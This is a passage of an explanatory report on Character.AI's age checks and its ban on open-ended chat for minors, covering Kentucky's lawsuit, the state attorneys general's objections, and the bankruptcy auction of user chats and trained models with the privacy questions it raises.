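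It isn't clear whether anyone has measured the share of minors the checks missed. A researcher could do it by recruiting teenagers who already had accounts, recording the birth dates they had entered, and counting how many still had open-ended chat after a few months. The study would need parental consent and teenagers willing to admit they still had access.

### What the company's user numbers can show

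Character.AI does not appear to have published how many accounts the age model flagged or how many minors lost chat. It has disclosed its total users, who numbered about 20 million a month in October 2025. A year later it had 12 million, who typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

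Users who had declared an age under 18 can account for at most a quarter of the drop of 8 million, because there were fewer than 2 million of them. The rest could include minors who had claimed to be adults until the model flagged them, as well as adults who couldn't verify their age or lost interest. A minor who stayed for Stories could still count as an active user.

### Kentucky's lawsuit of 8 January 2026

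Coleman sued Character Technologies and its two founders in a Kentucky state court on 8 January 2026. It was the first case any state had brought over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Coleman claims that the restriction on open-ended chat applies only to users who report that they are under 18, and that children can still easily reach open-ended chat with a fake birth date or by other known methods. In the detailed part of the complaint, he alleges "upon information and belief" that the new age checks are ineffective. Lawyers use this phrase for something they believe to be true but can't yet prove from direct knowledge.

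The claim that only self-declared minors are affected is hard to reconcile with adults' complaints in November 2025 that the system had flagged them. Few of those adults are likely to have entered a child's birth date, so the age model was evidently overruling the declared age on some accounts. The narrower claim that a false birth date often works is plausible, but the *60 Minutes* test supports it only weakly. The state may have better evidence, since the public copy of the complaint omits several passages right after these allegations.

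Kentucky also sued under its data-protection law. According to a summary on the legal-information site Mondaq, the state faults the company for failing to put up age gates, obtain parental consent or verify identity. It wants a court to order changes and award money. At the same time, some users were criticizing the company for asking too much about their identities.

Other cases against the company have ended in settlements, without a judge or jury deciding whether the claims were true. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company settled several family lawsuits in 2026 and that the court dismissed Megan Garcia's case in October after a settlement.

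### The states' notice of 14 October 2026

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told users it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of substantially all its assets.

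Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a 28-page notice as a warning to the judge and any buyer, and reserved the right to object later. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions that the states wanted a buyer to meet. These included continued restrictions on minors' open-ended chat and age assurance that doesn't rely only on self-declared birth dates, according to Bot Mutiny.

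The states argued that Character.AI's ban reaches only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, that it doesn't cover Stories, and that it "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The Illinois Attorney General called the measures incomplete and "not compulsory".

The criticism about identification is true of any age limit that depends on sorting users. The number of minors the company fails to identify matters more, but the published accounts of the notice don't give it. The company's chief executive had already conceded that people could get around the checks, but how often they do is also unknown.

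Character.AI deliberately left Stories out of the ban. Kentucky's allegation that Stories exposed minors to harmful material is a separate issue, and no court has decided it. The company had adopted the ban itself, so an American buyer that wanted teenage users back could have dropped it in most states without breaking a law written for chatbots.

The agreement of forty attorneys general carries some weight, particularly since several states had been investigating since 2024. Those states found possible violations, including insufficient age assurance, and tried to negotiate terms with the company before it went bankrupt. But the attorneys general based their notice partly on Kentucky's case, attaching Coleman's complaint as the first exhibit and taking their account figures from it. At that point, Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued.

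The company's public statements were general and did not answer the claim that minors were still getting through. When it introduced the ban, it called its measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative in many respects than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) found no response to the formal objection that the states filed in November. In December 2026 the company said it had upheld "high safety and privacy standards".

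### From the notice to the auction

In the bankruptcy sale, Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The app, brand, models and user accounts were for sale separately.

The company's first version of the contract for that second part, filed on 5 November, contained none of the states' nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that it was a template with the price and list of assets left blank. Under its terms, objections and investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious worsening of the business. A few days earlier, Judge Brendan Shannon had indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules.

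On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract depended on moving users' chats without further consent, and that the company's privacy promises in the contract ended when the sale closed. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, similarly found that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

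The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 20 November and asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general understood the sale to include users' chat histories, each linked to the user's profile.

The judge allowed the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

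Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It said chat histories were moving with the platform so existing users could carry on, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer.

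### Why age errors affect the sale

To keep that promise, the company has to sort its accounts by age. The states had warned in October that many minors' records from 2022 to 2025 were probably labeled as belonging to adults. An exclusion that relies on those records would miss any minors labeled this way.

Accounts with a declared age under 18 are easy to find. Removing the 2.1 million counted in March 2025 would leave about 19.5 million US accounts. If 5 percent of those belonged to minors, a figure invented for illustration, the buyer would receive 975,000 accounts containing children's conversations but labeled as adults'.

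The age model could find some of these, but a teenager who chatted under a false birth date in 2023 and then left would never have gone through the new checks. It isn't clear whether the company ran the model on dormant accounts like hers. If it didn't, her chats would be in the adult records.

Users have also grown older. Someone who was 15 when the website opened in September 2022 is now at least 19, so her account no longer counts as a minor's even if she gave her real birth date. The company's announcement doesn't make clear whether the sale would leave out the chats she had at 15. That depends on whether the company goes by her age at the time of each conversation or her age today.

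If the company excludes every account the age model flagged, an adult who was wrongly flagged and never managed to verify her age might lose her characters and chat histories in the transfer. The announcement doesn't explain whether the company will use the model's results, the declared ages or both.

Removing accounts also doesn't change the AI models, which are part of the sale. The company trains models on users' interactions, according to its own documentation, which Jones cites. Jones argues that a model can retain personal information from its training data, so deleting a child's chats does not prove that they are gone from the model. He wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models.

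Earlier cases have gone further. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any models built from it. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar requirement on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it had records of where its training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help a court apply the same remedy here, but they would mislabel the chats of any 14-year-old they list as an adult.

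### Court approval and the buyer's obligations

As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. The hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the sale around the end of the month. If the sale fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

An independent expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, will advise the judge on how a sale would affect the people whose data is involved. The states had asked for an ombudsman, as had the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, which called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. The office appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny, she is to report on any privacy problems and propose protections before assets change hands. This gives her reason to ask how the company will identify minors' accounts, though the order appointing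 her covers privacy, not the future of the chat ban.

The company's announcement includes no specific promise about age checks. The company says Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" existing safety and privacy standards, which could include the age model, Persona's checks and the ban itself. But a general commitment in a press release is much weaker than a contract term or a court order. The judge could still write the states' age-assurance condition into the order approving the sale. Otherwise the buyer would mainly have to follow laws such as California's and Australia's, which impose duties toward minors but do not require a company to end open-ended chat for everyone under 18.
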